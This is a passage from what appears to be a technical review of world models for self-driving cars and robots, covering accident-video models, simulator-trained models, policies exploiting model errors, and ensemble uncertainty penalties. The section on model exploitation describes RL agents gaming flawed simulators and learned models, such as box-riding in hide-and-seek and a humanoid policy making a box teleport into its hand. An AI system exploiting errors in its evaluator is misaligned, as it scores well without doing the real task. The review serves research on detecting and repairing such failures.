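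Before the dummy began to cross, Vista led to the right choice for all 30 images and the neutral model for 27. The neutral model's three errors were all braking too early, in the last image before the dummy moved. Once the dummy was crossing, the neutral model led to braking every time, but Vista did so only 30% of the time. In one example, Vista's video kept the dummy at a constant distance while the van drove on, and continuing scored 0.75 against 0.59 for braking. With the neutral model, continuing scored 0.06 and braking 0.98.

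This is encouraging because the model had never trained on images from this van. But the 60 images came from only six trials, so they are not 60 independent tests, and the van travelled at only about 2 to 4 metres per second. The model also took 23 seconds to generate each video, so it was choosing from recorded images and could not have driven the van.

### Adding danger from a simulator

Accident videos show real crashes but include no record of the steering, so the Wisconsin team had to estimate each car's path from the footage. A hand-built simulator records every command exactly. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a driving model on about 4 million clips of online driving video, 85,000 clips from NAVSIM and 88,000 from the CARLA simulator.

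About half of the CARLA clips show hazardous driving. In these, a competent driving program controls the car for one second, and then a script takes over for four. The script turns the wheel, forces a lane change, or disables the brakes and applies full throttle behind another vehicle. The model, also called ReSim, learns from these clips how such commands change the view from the car, and it learns what roads look like from the real footage.

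The simulated clips helped even with ordinary driving. In a test on 540 real recordings held out from ReSim's training, the researchers estimated the car's path from each generated video and compared it with the commanded path. The average error was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim trained without CARLA and 0.86 for the full version. The same method gave an error of 0.58 on the real videos, which is about as low as a model could be expected to score. There was no real footage for the hazardous commands, so fifteen people judged those videos, and ReSim received the most votes for both realism and following the path.

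Yang and colleagues also used the model to choose between two policies' plans in 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes. A second network, trained only on CARLA, scored each generated video. The chosen plans reached 74.1 out of 100, compared with 69.7 when ReSim had trained without the simulated clips. Plans chosen with Vista reached 59.2, worse than averaging the two plans (66.8). The 4.4-point gain from the simulated clips is more informative than the gap between ReSim and Vista, because Vista also differs in its network and in how it scores a plan. These figures can't be compared with the neutral model's 0.783, because the scenes and policies were different.

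ReSim's tests show that it follows dangerous commands more faithfully, which should reduce the most common failure of Vista and GEM. This doesn't establish whether it also predicts that a crossing van will keep crossing, and the tests don't count how many real collisions it would have predicted.

### What the simulator passes on

Like a robot model trained on simulated failures, ReSim can pick up its simulator's omissions. *SafeGen* (2026), a paper on generating dangerous driving videos, lists synthetic textures, simplified sensor artefacts and a limited set of manoeuvres as weaknesses of such simulators. The textures are probably the least serious for ReSim, because its real clips outnumber its simulated ones by about 46 to 1.

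The limited manoeuvres matter more, because ReSim's scripts make only the recording car behave badly. They contain no drunk driver drifting across the centre line or child running into the road. For dangers that other people cause, ReSim still depends mainly on real footage, in which the recording driver usually escaped harm. The scripts therefore fill one gap in the data, and people chose the limits of that gap in advance, as they do when building a model by hand.

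The physics of the crash also comes from the simulator. CARLA treats vehicles as rigid bodies, so they don't crumple on impact. The real accident videos in the Wisconsin study show such damage, and the neutral model sometimes reproduces it. Yang and colleagues did not measure how accurate ReSim's collisions are. One of the failures they show is a car wrongly crossing a parapet, so the network evidently did not learn from the simulated clips that a barrier always stops a car.

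ReSim's least visible inheritance from CARLA is in the network that scores its videos, which learned what counts as bad driving from CARLA's infraction score. That score penalises collisions, running red lights, leaving the road and driving unreasonably slowly. If ReSim correctly generated a video of a car driving into deep water, the network might not give it a low score unless the scene resembled one of those infractions. A planner can therefore fail to account for a hazard that the world model represents correctly, because the reward leaves it out.

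### How other drivers react

Unlike replayed traffic, a learned model can react to the car, but driving logs are poor evidence of how people react to bad driving. A careful driver usually changes lanes after seeing that the car behind has left room, so lane changes in the logs go together with drivers who make way. A network can learn that changing lanes *causes* others to make way, and then predict a safe outcome for a car that forces its way in.

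*ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly predicts how surrounding road users will react to the car's planned path. One part of the network estimates their future positions and speeds from that path and recent images. A video generator then produces video that fits these estimates. Training on the recorded positions gives the network direct feedback about other vehicles.

When the car followed its recorded path, ReactDrive kept the other vehicles closer to their real positions than Cosmos 3 did, with an average error 9.6% lower on one dataset and 25.5% lower on another. This test covers only the ordinary reactions already in the logs. No recording shows how the other vehicles would have reacted to an edited path, such as a sudden lane change, so people compared the videos instead. They preferred ReactDrive's reactions in 96% of 623 comparisons with five other models. This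 is strong evidence that the reactions look plausible, but much weaker evidence that real drivers would have reacted that way.

The study also reports the share of generated frames that show a likely collision, and treats a lower share as better. ReactDrive scored 0.26% on the first dataset and Cosmos 3 scored 0.47%. The researchers applied the same five manoeuvres, including acceleration and lane changes, to every scene, so some of them might well have caused a crash in reality. Without knowing how many collisions there should have been, readers can't tell whether a low rate is good. A model that never showed a collision would get a perfect score on this measure, but the worst possible score on the Wisconsin team's accident scenes.

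### The case for broad pretraining

The best argument for learned models is that they may represent events nobody thought to write down. Waymo (2026) makes this argument in a February blog post, *The Waymo World Model*. Its driving model is adapted from Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo says this lets engineers explore situations its own cars have never recorded, whereas most driving simulators learn only from their developers' own road data.

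The post shows a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. Engineers can request such scenes in words, place road users in them and change the simulated car's route. The model produces lidar data as well as camera images, which is unusual. Only 45 of the 163 papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed explicitly report any sensor output beyond ordinary colour images.

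The demonstrations show that the model can generate these scenes, which is already useful because engineers can test whether their software detects an elephant without having to find a real one. But the post doesn't measure the model's accuracy. It doesn't show whether the elephant moves as a real one would when a car approaches, or whether the flood water would stop a car. Simulating floods evidently didn't guarantee that the cars would handle them correctly, since the incident behind Waymo's flood recall happened about two months after the post.

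In Axios's *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waymo says its internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date, but it has not shared the figures. Its competitor Waabi reported a realism score of 99.7% from comparing how its vehicle drives in simulation and in reality. Such a test does measure realism, but it needs a real drive to match every simulated one, so it can hardly cover tornadoes or serious crashes. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, asked "Where's the ground truth?" when he raised the same problem with synthetic data.

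*Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a model that supplements learned images with explicit lists of objects and road elements, which it uses for safety checks and physically correct simulation. The model may get its broad knowledge from video while these more traditional structures constrain the motion, though the description doesn't specify how much each part contributes.

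Tests of other broadly trained models suggest that they need such constraints. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, gave eight video models the first image of a vehicle collision and a description of what was about to happen. They reconstructed the vehicles' movements from the generated video and measured how much the total momentum changed on impact, relative to the momentum the vehicles brought into it:

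$$J_p = \frac{\lVert p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}} \rVert}{\sum_i m_i \lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

In a real collision, the score should be close to zero because the vehicles push on each other with equal and opposite forces. The best model, the larger version of Cosmos-Predict2, scored 0.68, and Google's Veo 3.1 scored 0.77. In one of Veo's videos, two vehicles almost stopped on impact and then sped up again.

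The scores exaggerate the physical errors for two reasons. The reference recordings scored 0.31, so the reconstruction adds a good deal of error. Videos in which the vehicles never touched also automatically scored 1, so the average mixes physically impossible collisions with missing ones. Both are failures for a safety engineer, but only the missing collisions show that the model is optimistic. Further training on crashes lowered the smaller Cosmos model's score from 0.89 to 0.65, though some of that improvement may have come from more of its videos containing a collision.

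Simulated clips also improved ReSim, even though it had started from a general video generator and trained on 1,700 hours of online driving footage from around the world. Such varied video shows many kinds of events but rarely includes a record of the driver's commands, so a model learns less from it about which action leads to which outcome.

Waymo also proposes using its model to revisit real drives, for instance to check whether a car that yielded could safely have kept going. This question is about one particular occasion, and the images from before the decision may not contain the answer. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, tested this in 186 CARLA scenes. In some, a car came out of a side street after the point where the prediction began. The researchers reran each scene with the camera car accelerating or braking, so they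 knew that the other car would still have appeared. They then had Vista and another model, DrivingWorld, predict the altered drive from the earlier images.

The two models scored between 0.24 and 0.38 overall, on a scale where 0 means the video matches a rerun without the event and 1 means it matches the true rerun. In the side-street examples, the emerging car was absent. The models had no way to predict that it would come, so the fault is more in how people use them than in what they learned. When Zhang and colleagues transferred the relevant parts of the later recording into the new camera view, the scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70 without retraining. Waymo's post doesn't specify whether its model uses the later part of a recording in this way. If it doesn't, a simulation could indicate that the car should have kept going, because the vehicle it yielded to would be missing.

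## What goes wrong when a policy is trained or planned inside an imperfect model?

A world model can predict the results of recorded actions well and still be a bad place to train a policy, because the policy moves towards actions that score highly in the model, including ones nobody has recorded. In *model-based reinforcement learning*, an agent uses a world model to plan its actions, improve its policy, or both. Many agents alternate between collecting real experience, updating the model and improving the policy. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that the model's errors then build up along the paths the policy takes. New experience can correct these errors, but a simulator, or a model trained once on old recordings, stays the same while the policy changes.

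### What the training target leaves out

What a learned model keeps depends partly on what its training asks it to predict. The Dreamer agents, a widely used family, learn to reconstruct what they see. A network compresses the images so far into a latent state $z_t$, and other networks use it to predict the image, the reward and the next latent state. For each step, the training maximises

$$\log p(o_t \mid z_t) + \log p(r_t \mid z_t) - D_{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big).$$

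The first term favours latent states from which the network can reconstruct the image $o_t$, and the second favours those from which it can predict the reward $r_t$. The third penalises any difference between the latent state inferred from the new image and the one predicted before the image arrived. The policy then trains on rollouts of latent states.

MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, has no term for the image. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) gives its loss as

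$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\;\sum_{x \in \{\pi,\, v,\, r\}} H(x_k, \hat x_k).$$

After $k$ steps inside the model, MuZero has to predict the action probabilities $\pi_k$ that its search produced, the value $v_k$ and the reward $r_k$. The cross-entropy $H$ measures how far each prediction $\hat x_k$ is from its target $x_k$. MuZero's latent state can leave out anything that doesn't help with these three predictions.

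Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the case for such models. Reinforcement learning estimates values by repeating the *Bellman update*, which adds the reward for one step to the discounted value of the state that follows:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big].$$

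Two models are *value equivalent*, for a set of policies and a set of value functions $v$, if they produce the same update for every pair of policy and value function. Grimm and colleagues argue that a network with limited capacity should use it to get these updates right, since a value-based planner uses nothing else.

A model can leave out a hazard that has never affected the reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each peach it lifts, and a glass sometimes stands next to the bowl. A fast lift succeeds 90% of the time with or without the glass. When the glass is there, a fast lift breaks it 5% of the time, but this carries no penalty and doesn't affect later lifts. A model can merge the two situations into one state and still get every update right. If the engineers then add a penalty of 100 for breaking a glass, the true value of a fast lift beside one becomes 0.9 − 5 = −4.1, but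 the merged model still gives 0.9. Changing the reward doesn't correct this because the model doesn't represent broken glasses, so it can't apply the penalty.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or value functions to the two sets can only shrink the range of acceptable models, until only the true one is left. The range can still be large after many additions. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities contain 360 free numbers. Requiring a model to be right about all policies for five independent value functions can still leave up to 200 of those numbers undetermined. It takes ten such functions to determine them all.

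A model trained to reconstruct images is penalized for leaving out the glass, because the glass is in the picture, but the penalty is slight if the glass is small.

### MuZero on policies unlike its own

In practice, MuZero's model isn't even value equivalent for the policy that collected its data. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those sequences earned. The errors were close to zero over a step or two, but grew with the length of the sequence and were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

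This limits how much an agent can learn by planning. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models saved early in training gave very inaccurate evaluations of the policies that the same agent used later. If a better policy doesn't score higher in the model, the agent won't find it by searching the model more thoroughly.

MuZero plans by simulating many action sequences and exploring the promising ones further. A learned *policy prior* steers the search towards actions the agent already favours. When He and colleagues removed the prior, the search failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. In the pole task it worked somewhat, but far less well than the same search using the true rules. The prior therefore keeps the search where the model is accurate, as well as saving time.

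These tests replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with random play inside the model, which made planning harder than usual. He et al. also didn't run the same tests on a model that reconstructs images. The results fit the idea that a narrow training target makes a model fragile, but narrow data could have had the same effect.

### Strong agents with weak models

A study of Pong suggests that reconstructing images is not enough either. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents whose models all train partly on reconstructing or predicting images. They froze each agent's finished model, trained a new policy from scratch inside it with the agent's own learning method, and tested that policy in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

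| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Lu and colleagues also let an independent policy, trained in real Pong, play inside each frozen model. The ball disappeared or reversed direction for no reason, bounces off the paddle went wrong, and in STORM the paddle didn't respond to commands. The same models had looked consistent when their own agents' policies played in them, so testing with only those policies would have missed the faults.

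The drop in scores extends beyond Pong. Of 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse than the originals in 22 to 26, depending on the agent. DIAMOND needed too much compute to include. Each agent had only one training run, but a difference this large and this common is unlikely to be luck.

The original agents may do well because their models only have to be accurate near the current policy, and fresh experience keeps correcting those models. Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the policies continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no consistent pattern. Constant correction therefore explains only part of the gap.

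Pong's ball is so small that it has little effect on a loss averaged over the whole image, so Lu and colleagues added a separate loss for the ball's pixels. In a harder test, where the policy learns directly from generated images, this raised the real-game score by 6 to 12 points for four of the five models, though the best of them still reached only −1.0. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the weight of the ball loss using the same kind of real-game score. The fifth model, STORM, stayed at −21, which makes sense if its main fault is that the paddle doesn't respond to commands. The method also requires someone to know in advance that the ball matters.

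### How policies exploit a model

*Model exploitation* means that a policy does well in the model because of the model's errors. A low score in the real game is not enough to show that this happened, because the policy may have learned nothing useful in the model.

Hand-built simulators have a long record of this. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects many cases. In one, simulated creatures sank slightly into the ground between time steps, and the force the simulator used to push them out gave them extra energy to move with. Robot simulators use the same kind of correction for overlapping bodies in their contact models.

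*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) gives further examples from OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. Hiders exploited the contact physics to push ramps out of the play area so that seekers couldn't use them. Seekers learned to stand on a box, hold on to it and ride it over the hiders' walls. They could do this because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, even when they weren't touching the floor. The simulator left out the need to push against the ground, which makes this impossible for a person.

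The best-known case in a learned model comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They trained a model of a video game in which the player must dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. A policy trained inside the model found movements that kept fireballs from forming and made half-formed ones fade away. With the model's randomness set very low, the policy survived for about 2,100 time steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game. Making the model more random made these movements unreliable, and at the best setting the policy survived for about 900 steps in the model and 1,100 in the real game.

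Better models still have this problem. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for the G1 humanoid inside a video world model with 1.4 billion parameters. The policy had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. In one rollout, it moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into the hand. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

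Both rollouts resemble the optimistic predictions of other video models, except that here the policy had learned to cause them. Most recordings of a hand in a lifting pose probably also show a box in the hand, so the pose alone may have made the model draw one.

### Why search finds errors that random tests miss

Suppose a model scores every plan correctly except one in 10,000, which fails but gets a predicted score of 1, the maximum. The best plan that works scores 0.8. An engineer who checks 1,000 random plans has about a 10% chance of finding a misjudged plan. A planner that compares 10,000 random plans has a 63% chance of including one, and a planner that compares 100,000 almost certainly will. Whenever a planner includes a misjudged plan, it picks a plan that fails, because no working plan scores above 0.8.

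When a planner searches inside a model, pessimistic errors do less harm than optimistic ones. If the model wrongly predicts that a good plan will fail, the planner chooses another, which may be slightly worse. Search therefore favors plans the model overrates, even if the model is too pessimistic just as often as it is too optimistic. Training a policy can find these optimistic errors more efficiently than trying random plans, because a movement that triggers an error even slightly earns a slightly higher reward, so training reinforces it.

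*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper from Edinburgh and Stanford, shows how hard it is to rule this out. It calls a model exploitable if there are two policies that the model and reality rank in opposite order:

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{but}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

Here $J$ is a policy's value in reality and $\hat J$ its value in the model. If a tiny adjustment to a policy raises its value in the model but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the adjustment form such a pair. The paper proves that if no such adjustment exists, the model and reality rank all policies the same way, except in the trivial case where all policies have equal value in one of them. An imperfect model is therefore exploitable unless its errors happen to leave the whole ranking unchanged. The result covers any set of policies that allows small adjustments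 in every direction, including the set of all nearly optimal ones. It applies to both hand-built and learned models, because the proof only compares their transition probabilities with the real ones.

The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but the difference in value may be too small to matter. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ becomes possible. For rewards between 0 and 1, this safe horizon is

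$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2},$$

where $\delta$ is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to wrong next states. For the model that ignores a half-percent chance of dropping the peach, $\delta = 0.005$. To rule out reversals larger than one unit of reward, the effective horizon must be at most 15 steps. At 100 steps, the formula rules out only reversals larger than 33.1, which is also Lobel and Parr's limit for the error in a single policy's value. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, so they describe robots only approximately.

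### Penalising predictions the model is unsure about

The main remedy for learned models is to make uncertain predictions less attractive. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed it for *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent has a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more. They train several networks on the same recordings, which together form an *ensemble*, and change the reward to

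$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy may still enter unfamiliar territory, but only if the predicted reward there is high enough to pay for the risk.

Yu and colleagues prove that if $u$ is never smaller than the true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalised score never exceeds the policy's real value, so the policy can't gain by exploiting the model. With rewards up to 1 and a discount of 0.99, the $\lambda$ in the proof is 99. The peach model's error $\varepsilon_T$ is 0.01, so the penalty would be 0.99 per step, almost the whole reward for holding the peach. Engineers therefore choose a smaller $\lambda$ by trial and give up the guarantee. They also can't compute an error estimate that is certain to be large enough.

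In the practical version of MOPO, each network predicts a range for the next state, and $u$ is the widest of these ranges rather than a measure of disagreement between the networks. MOPO had a higher average score than a similar method without the penalty in 11 of 12 benchmark settings, though some of the differences were small. In the other setting, a one-legged hopper with recordings from a skilled and a half-trained policy, MOPO scored 24 and the method without the penalty scored 56. In a separate task, where a simulated four-legged "ant" had to run in a direction absent from the recordings, MOPO scored 2,531 and the method without the penalty scored 14.

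Later methods often use disagreement between the networks instead. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, applied this to ANYmal, the four-legged robot. Five networks predict the robot's next observation, and

$$u = \text{Var}_b\big[\mu_b\big]$$

is the variance of their predictions $\mu_b$. Networks that start from different random weights tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to differ where they have little. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, the policies scored well in the model, but outside it the robot often collided with things or failed to walk. At 2.0 and above, the policies became too cautious to learn much. An engineer can find the values in between only by testing policies outside the model, which is what offline learning tries to avoid.

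### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Disagreement between networks shows where the data left their predictions unconstrained, but it can't reveal an error they all learned from that data. Suppose five networks learn from recordings with survivorship bias, in which the peach never slips. They predict that a weak grip will hold the peach with probabilities of 0.99, 1.00, 0.99, 1.00 and 0.99, when the true probability is 0.2. The standard deviation of these predictions is only 0.005, so a penalty with $\lambda = 1$ lowers the predicted reward from 0.994 to 0.989, and a firm grip that really earns 0.8 still looks worse. For the firm grip to win, $\lambda$ would have to be about 40, but then an action whose predictions had a standard deviation of just 0.02 would have its predicted reward cut by 0.8. Adding a hundred more networks wouldn't help, since they would learn from the same recordings.

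The networks in an ensemble can also be too similar in construction. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the released ANYmal model of Li and colleagues, whose five networks share most of their layers and differ only at the end. Anything the shared layers discard is missing from all five predictions. The code also feeds every network the average of the five predictions at each step, so their predicted paths can't diverge. After 100 steps, only 4.6% of the errors were within one standard deviation of the ensemble, compared with the 68% expected if the ensemble's spread matched its errors. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%.

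The disagreement still tended to be higher where the errors were larger, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. A larger $\lambda$ could correct a spread that is always too small by the same factor, but here the factor changes with rollout length. Singh tested one robot with one gait and trained no policies, so the effect on a policy's performance is unknown.

The good ranking may not hold for unfamiliar actions. In a different family of models, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a correlation between disagreement and error of 0.678 for actions like those of a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 for random actions. A penalty is supposed to protect a policy when it departs from the recorded behaviour, but in this test the correlation nearly disappeared when the actions did so.

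In Dreamer-type models, disagreement can even fall while the error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) ran 50-step rollouts in four simulated movement tasks and replayed the same actions in the original simulator. When a rollout started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon dropped to the level of familiar states, while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The rollouts seemed to drift back towards states that were common in the data, where the networks' predictions agree, although the body in the original simulator would not have been in those states.

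The rollouts also predicted systematically higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. A trained agent's data contain many successful states, so a drift towards common states is probably also a drift towards success. Berger and colleagues base the drift on two-dimensional plots and present it as an observation, not a firm result. But they measured the growing error and inflated rewards, which are enough to show that a penalty on disagreement would do little late in such a rollout.

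### Patching a rule or collecting new data

When a policy fails outside its model, engineers first have to find out whether the model caused the failure. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes agents that failed even with error-free dynamics. They trained on short rollouts, and some states appeared only at the end of a rollout. The agents never tried an action from those states, so training did not correct any overestimates of those states' value.

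If the fault is in a hand-built model, an engineer can look for the rule that allowed the exploit. In hide-and-seek, letting agents push themselves along only while touching the floor would stop box-riding with every box on every map. The engineer can then rerun the old policy to confirm that the trick no longer works. Another option is to leave the physics alone and change the reward, as OpenAI did when it penalised agents for leaving the play area. Either way, the repair covers only the exploit that somebody noticed, and agents may find another in the next round of training.

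A learned model has no such rule to edit. Amigo and colleagues ran the policies that exploited the model on the real humanoid, recorded what happened to the box and trained the model further on the recordings. This gave the model examples it lacked, such as a hand in a lifting pose with no box in it. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of recordings to the original 16.5. They also had a person in a virtual-reality headset control the robot inside the model to look for weak spots.

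In rollouts from the repaired model, the box no longer teleported or slid by itself, and the final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. Amigo and colleagues don't report the same test for a policy trained in the unrepaired model, so it is unclear how much the repairs contributed to this success. A good model was evidently not enough, because a policy trained in the same repaired model with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, succeeded in only 1 of 10 attempts.

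Seven rounds were necessary partly because each repair to the model also changes the policy. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), which trains robot policies that follow spoken or written instructions, points out that an improved policy makes different mistakes, so it tests parts of the model that the earlier data didn't cover. To correct these parts, it feeds recordings of each new policy back into the model. *VLAW* (2026) does the same with real attempts and keeps both the failures and the successes. *WoVR* (2026) also restricts how the policy may use the model, which reduces the number of errors that the new data have to correct.

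Retraining doesn't require anyone to understand why the box teleported. Patching a simulator requires a diagnosis and sometimes a measurement, as when the engineers discovered the drawer's damper and catch by pulling on it. But an engineer can see from a new rule where it applies, whereas nobody can be sure how far a retrained network's correction extends, for example to a box of another shape. Retraining also requires someone to carry out the exploit in reality. With a humanoid and a cardboard box, the worst outcome is usually a failed grasp. If a car's policy has learned that pedestrians vanish when it accelerates, engineers would need to test it on a closed track with a dummy, or in a simulator that has its own omissions.

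## When both kinds are tested on the same events, what does each get wrong?

Most studies test only a hand-built model or only a learned one, so their error rates come from different tasks and can't be compared directly. A few studies have tested both kinds on the same events. Some compare each model's predictions with recorded motion, such as that of a tossed cube. Others run the same robot policies in both kinds of model and compare the success rates with those on a real robot.

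### How a network learns to simulate a collision

The learned models in the motion tests are *graph network simulators*. Unlike video models, they receive the position and shape of every object instead of an image. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Rigid Body Contact Models*, describe one that treats a cube as eight corners joined by edges. Each corner $i$ starts with a list of numbers $h_i$ that encodes its last five velocities and its distance from the floor. In its basic form, a graph network then repeats this update several times:

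$$m_{ij} = f_e(h_i, h_j, d_{ij}), \qquad h_i \leftarrow f_v\Big(h_i, \sum_j m_{ij}\Big).$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the displacement between two connected corners, and $f_e$ and $f_v$ are small neural networks. Each round carries the effect of an impact at one corner a little further through the cube. Another network then converts each corner's numbers into an acceleration, from which the simulator computes the next velocity and position. Because the corners move separately, the cube can distort slightly, so another program then fits the original rigid shape to the corners.

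In *Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics*, Allen, Lopez Guevara and colleagues (2023) trained a general-purpose graph network on only 8 to 16 real cube tosses. It predicted the cube's motion more accurately than highly engineered robot simulators did. The network contains no friction coefficient or contact law, so it has to learn from recordings that a corner moving down near the floor soon stops or moves up. The paper was testing a claim researchers had often made, that deep networks can't learn this without a special module for contact because they compute continuous functions and a collision changes velocity almost instantly.

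So few tosses can be enough because the same small networks handle every corner at every time step. *Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025) describes a set of 570 real tosses with about 60,000 time steps, or about 105 per toss. Eight such tosses would contain more than 6,000 examples of how a corner moves, although only a small share would show an impact. The network also isn't tied to an approximate contact law like the one Acosta and colleagues could not fit to every toss.

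A later graph network, FIGNet, was trained on 128 recordings of a robot pushing objects across a flat surface. It outperformed MuJoCo, PyBullet (the Python version of Bullet) and an analytic model made specifically for pushing. Its developers suggest that it captured torsional friction (resistance to twisting), which was probably missing from the simulated landings of the Cassie robot, and that it tolerated small errors in the recorded positions. In a hand-built engine, such errors can greatly change the contact forces.

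The training and test recordings in these tests came from the same equipment, so the tests show that a network can learn how one cube moves on one table from little data, but not how well it would predict motion with a heavier cube or a wet table. The researchers also gave the network the objects' positions and shapes, which a robot would have to estimate from its cameras. Lopez-Guevara, Rubanova and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Face Interaction Graph Networks to Real World Scenes*, addressed part of this problem by reconstructing objects from photographs and simulating how they would fall. They used default values for mass and friction and did not compare the results with real motion. They had also trained the network on simulated collisions from PyBullet, so its physics came from a hand-built engine.

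A network can also do better than a hand-built engine when sensors record only part of a robot's state. *Learning Differentiable Tensegrity Dynamics* (2024) describes a graph network that used such partial data to predict the motion of a real robot, made of three rods held together by cables, more accurately than an earlier hand-built engine.

### Bouncing cubes and colliding cubes

To test where each approach fails, Guo and colleagues used Bullet as a stand-in for reality and generated 12,000 simulated tosses, varying the objects' friction, bounciness, shape and number. For each variant, they trained a graph network on 275 tosses and fitted MuJoCo's friction, stiffness and damping to the same tosses. MuJoCo and Bullet use different contact laws, and this difference represents the gap between a hand-built simulator and the real world.

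As the cubes became bouncier, MuJoCo's position error rose steadily while the network's stayed fairly constant. Rotation error rose quickly for both. Both methods did better without friction, but once there was friction, adding more did not make either steadily worse.

When several cubes moved at once, the network's characteristic error was to predict that they would sink much further into each other than into the floor. Every toss includes contact with the floor, always at the same height. Cubes hit each other less often, and can do so anywhere and from any direction, so the network had fewer examples of each kind of collision to learn from. MuJoCo applies its contact rule wherever bodies meet, and engineers tune such engines to keep the overlap small.

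This is the clearest evidence that the two kinds make different mistakes. MuJoCo's rule was somewhat wrong for bouncy objects but applied to every collision, including rare ones. The network had no such rule to correct, but it was unreliable where it had little training data. The test is limited because the Bullet simulator stood in for reality, so the network never had to handle measurement errors or effects that Bullet leaves out.

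### Measuring whether a model ranks policies correctly

A robot policy encounters a much wider range of events than a tossed cube, so researchers usually compare success rates instead of paths. They run several policies in the model and on a real robot, and report two numbers. Pearson's correlation $r$ is 1 if the predicted success rates, plotted against the real ones, lie on a rising straight line. The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how seriously the model misorders the policies:

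$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the model misorders } i \text{ and } j].$$

$R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $N$ is the number of policies. Suppose three policies actually succeed 80%, 60% and 20% of the time, and the model predicts 50%, 60% and 10%. The model ranks the best two in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 20 points, so the MMRV is (20 + 20 + 0)/3, or about 13 points.

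Correlation and MMRV can both look good when the predicted success rates are far off. *SimFoundry* (2026), which describes a system that builds simulated scenes automatically, reports results for three policies that stack dishes. They succeeded 100%, 100% and 40% of the time in reality but 34%, 64% and 0% in the simulator, yet the correlation was 0.883 and the MMRV was zero. When the task was storing a marker pen, the average success rate was 47% in reality and 8% in the simulator, with a correlation of 0.915.

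A simple formula explains how this can happen. Suppose a model turns a share $a$ of real failures into successes and a share $b$ of real successes into failures. A policy with a real success rate $p$ then gets a predicted rate of

$$\hat p = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every policy, this is a straight line. With both at 30%, a policy that always fails gets a predicted success rate of 30%, one that always succeeds gets 70%, and $r$ is exactly 1. A high correlation therefore means that the model's errors affect the tested policies in a similar way, but those errors can still be large.

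### The same policies in both kinds of model

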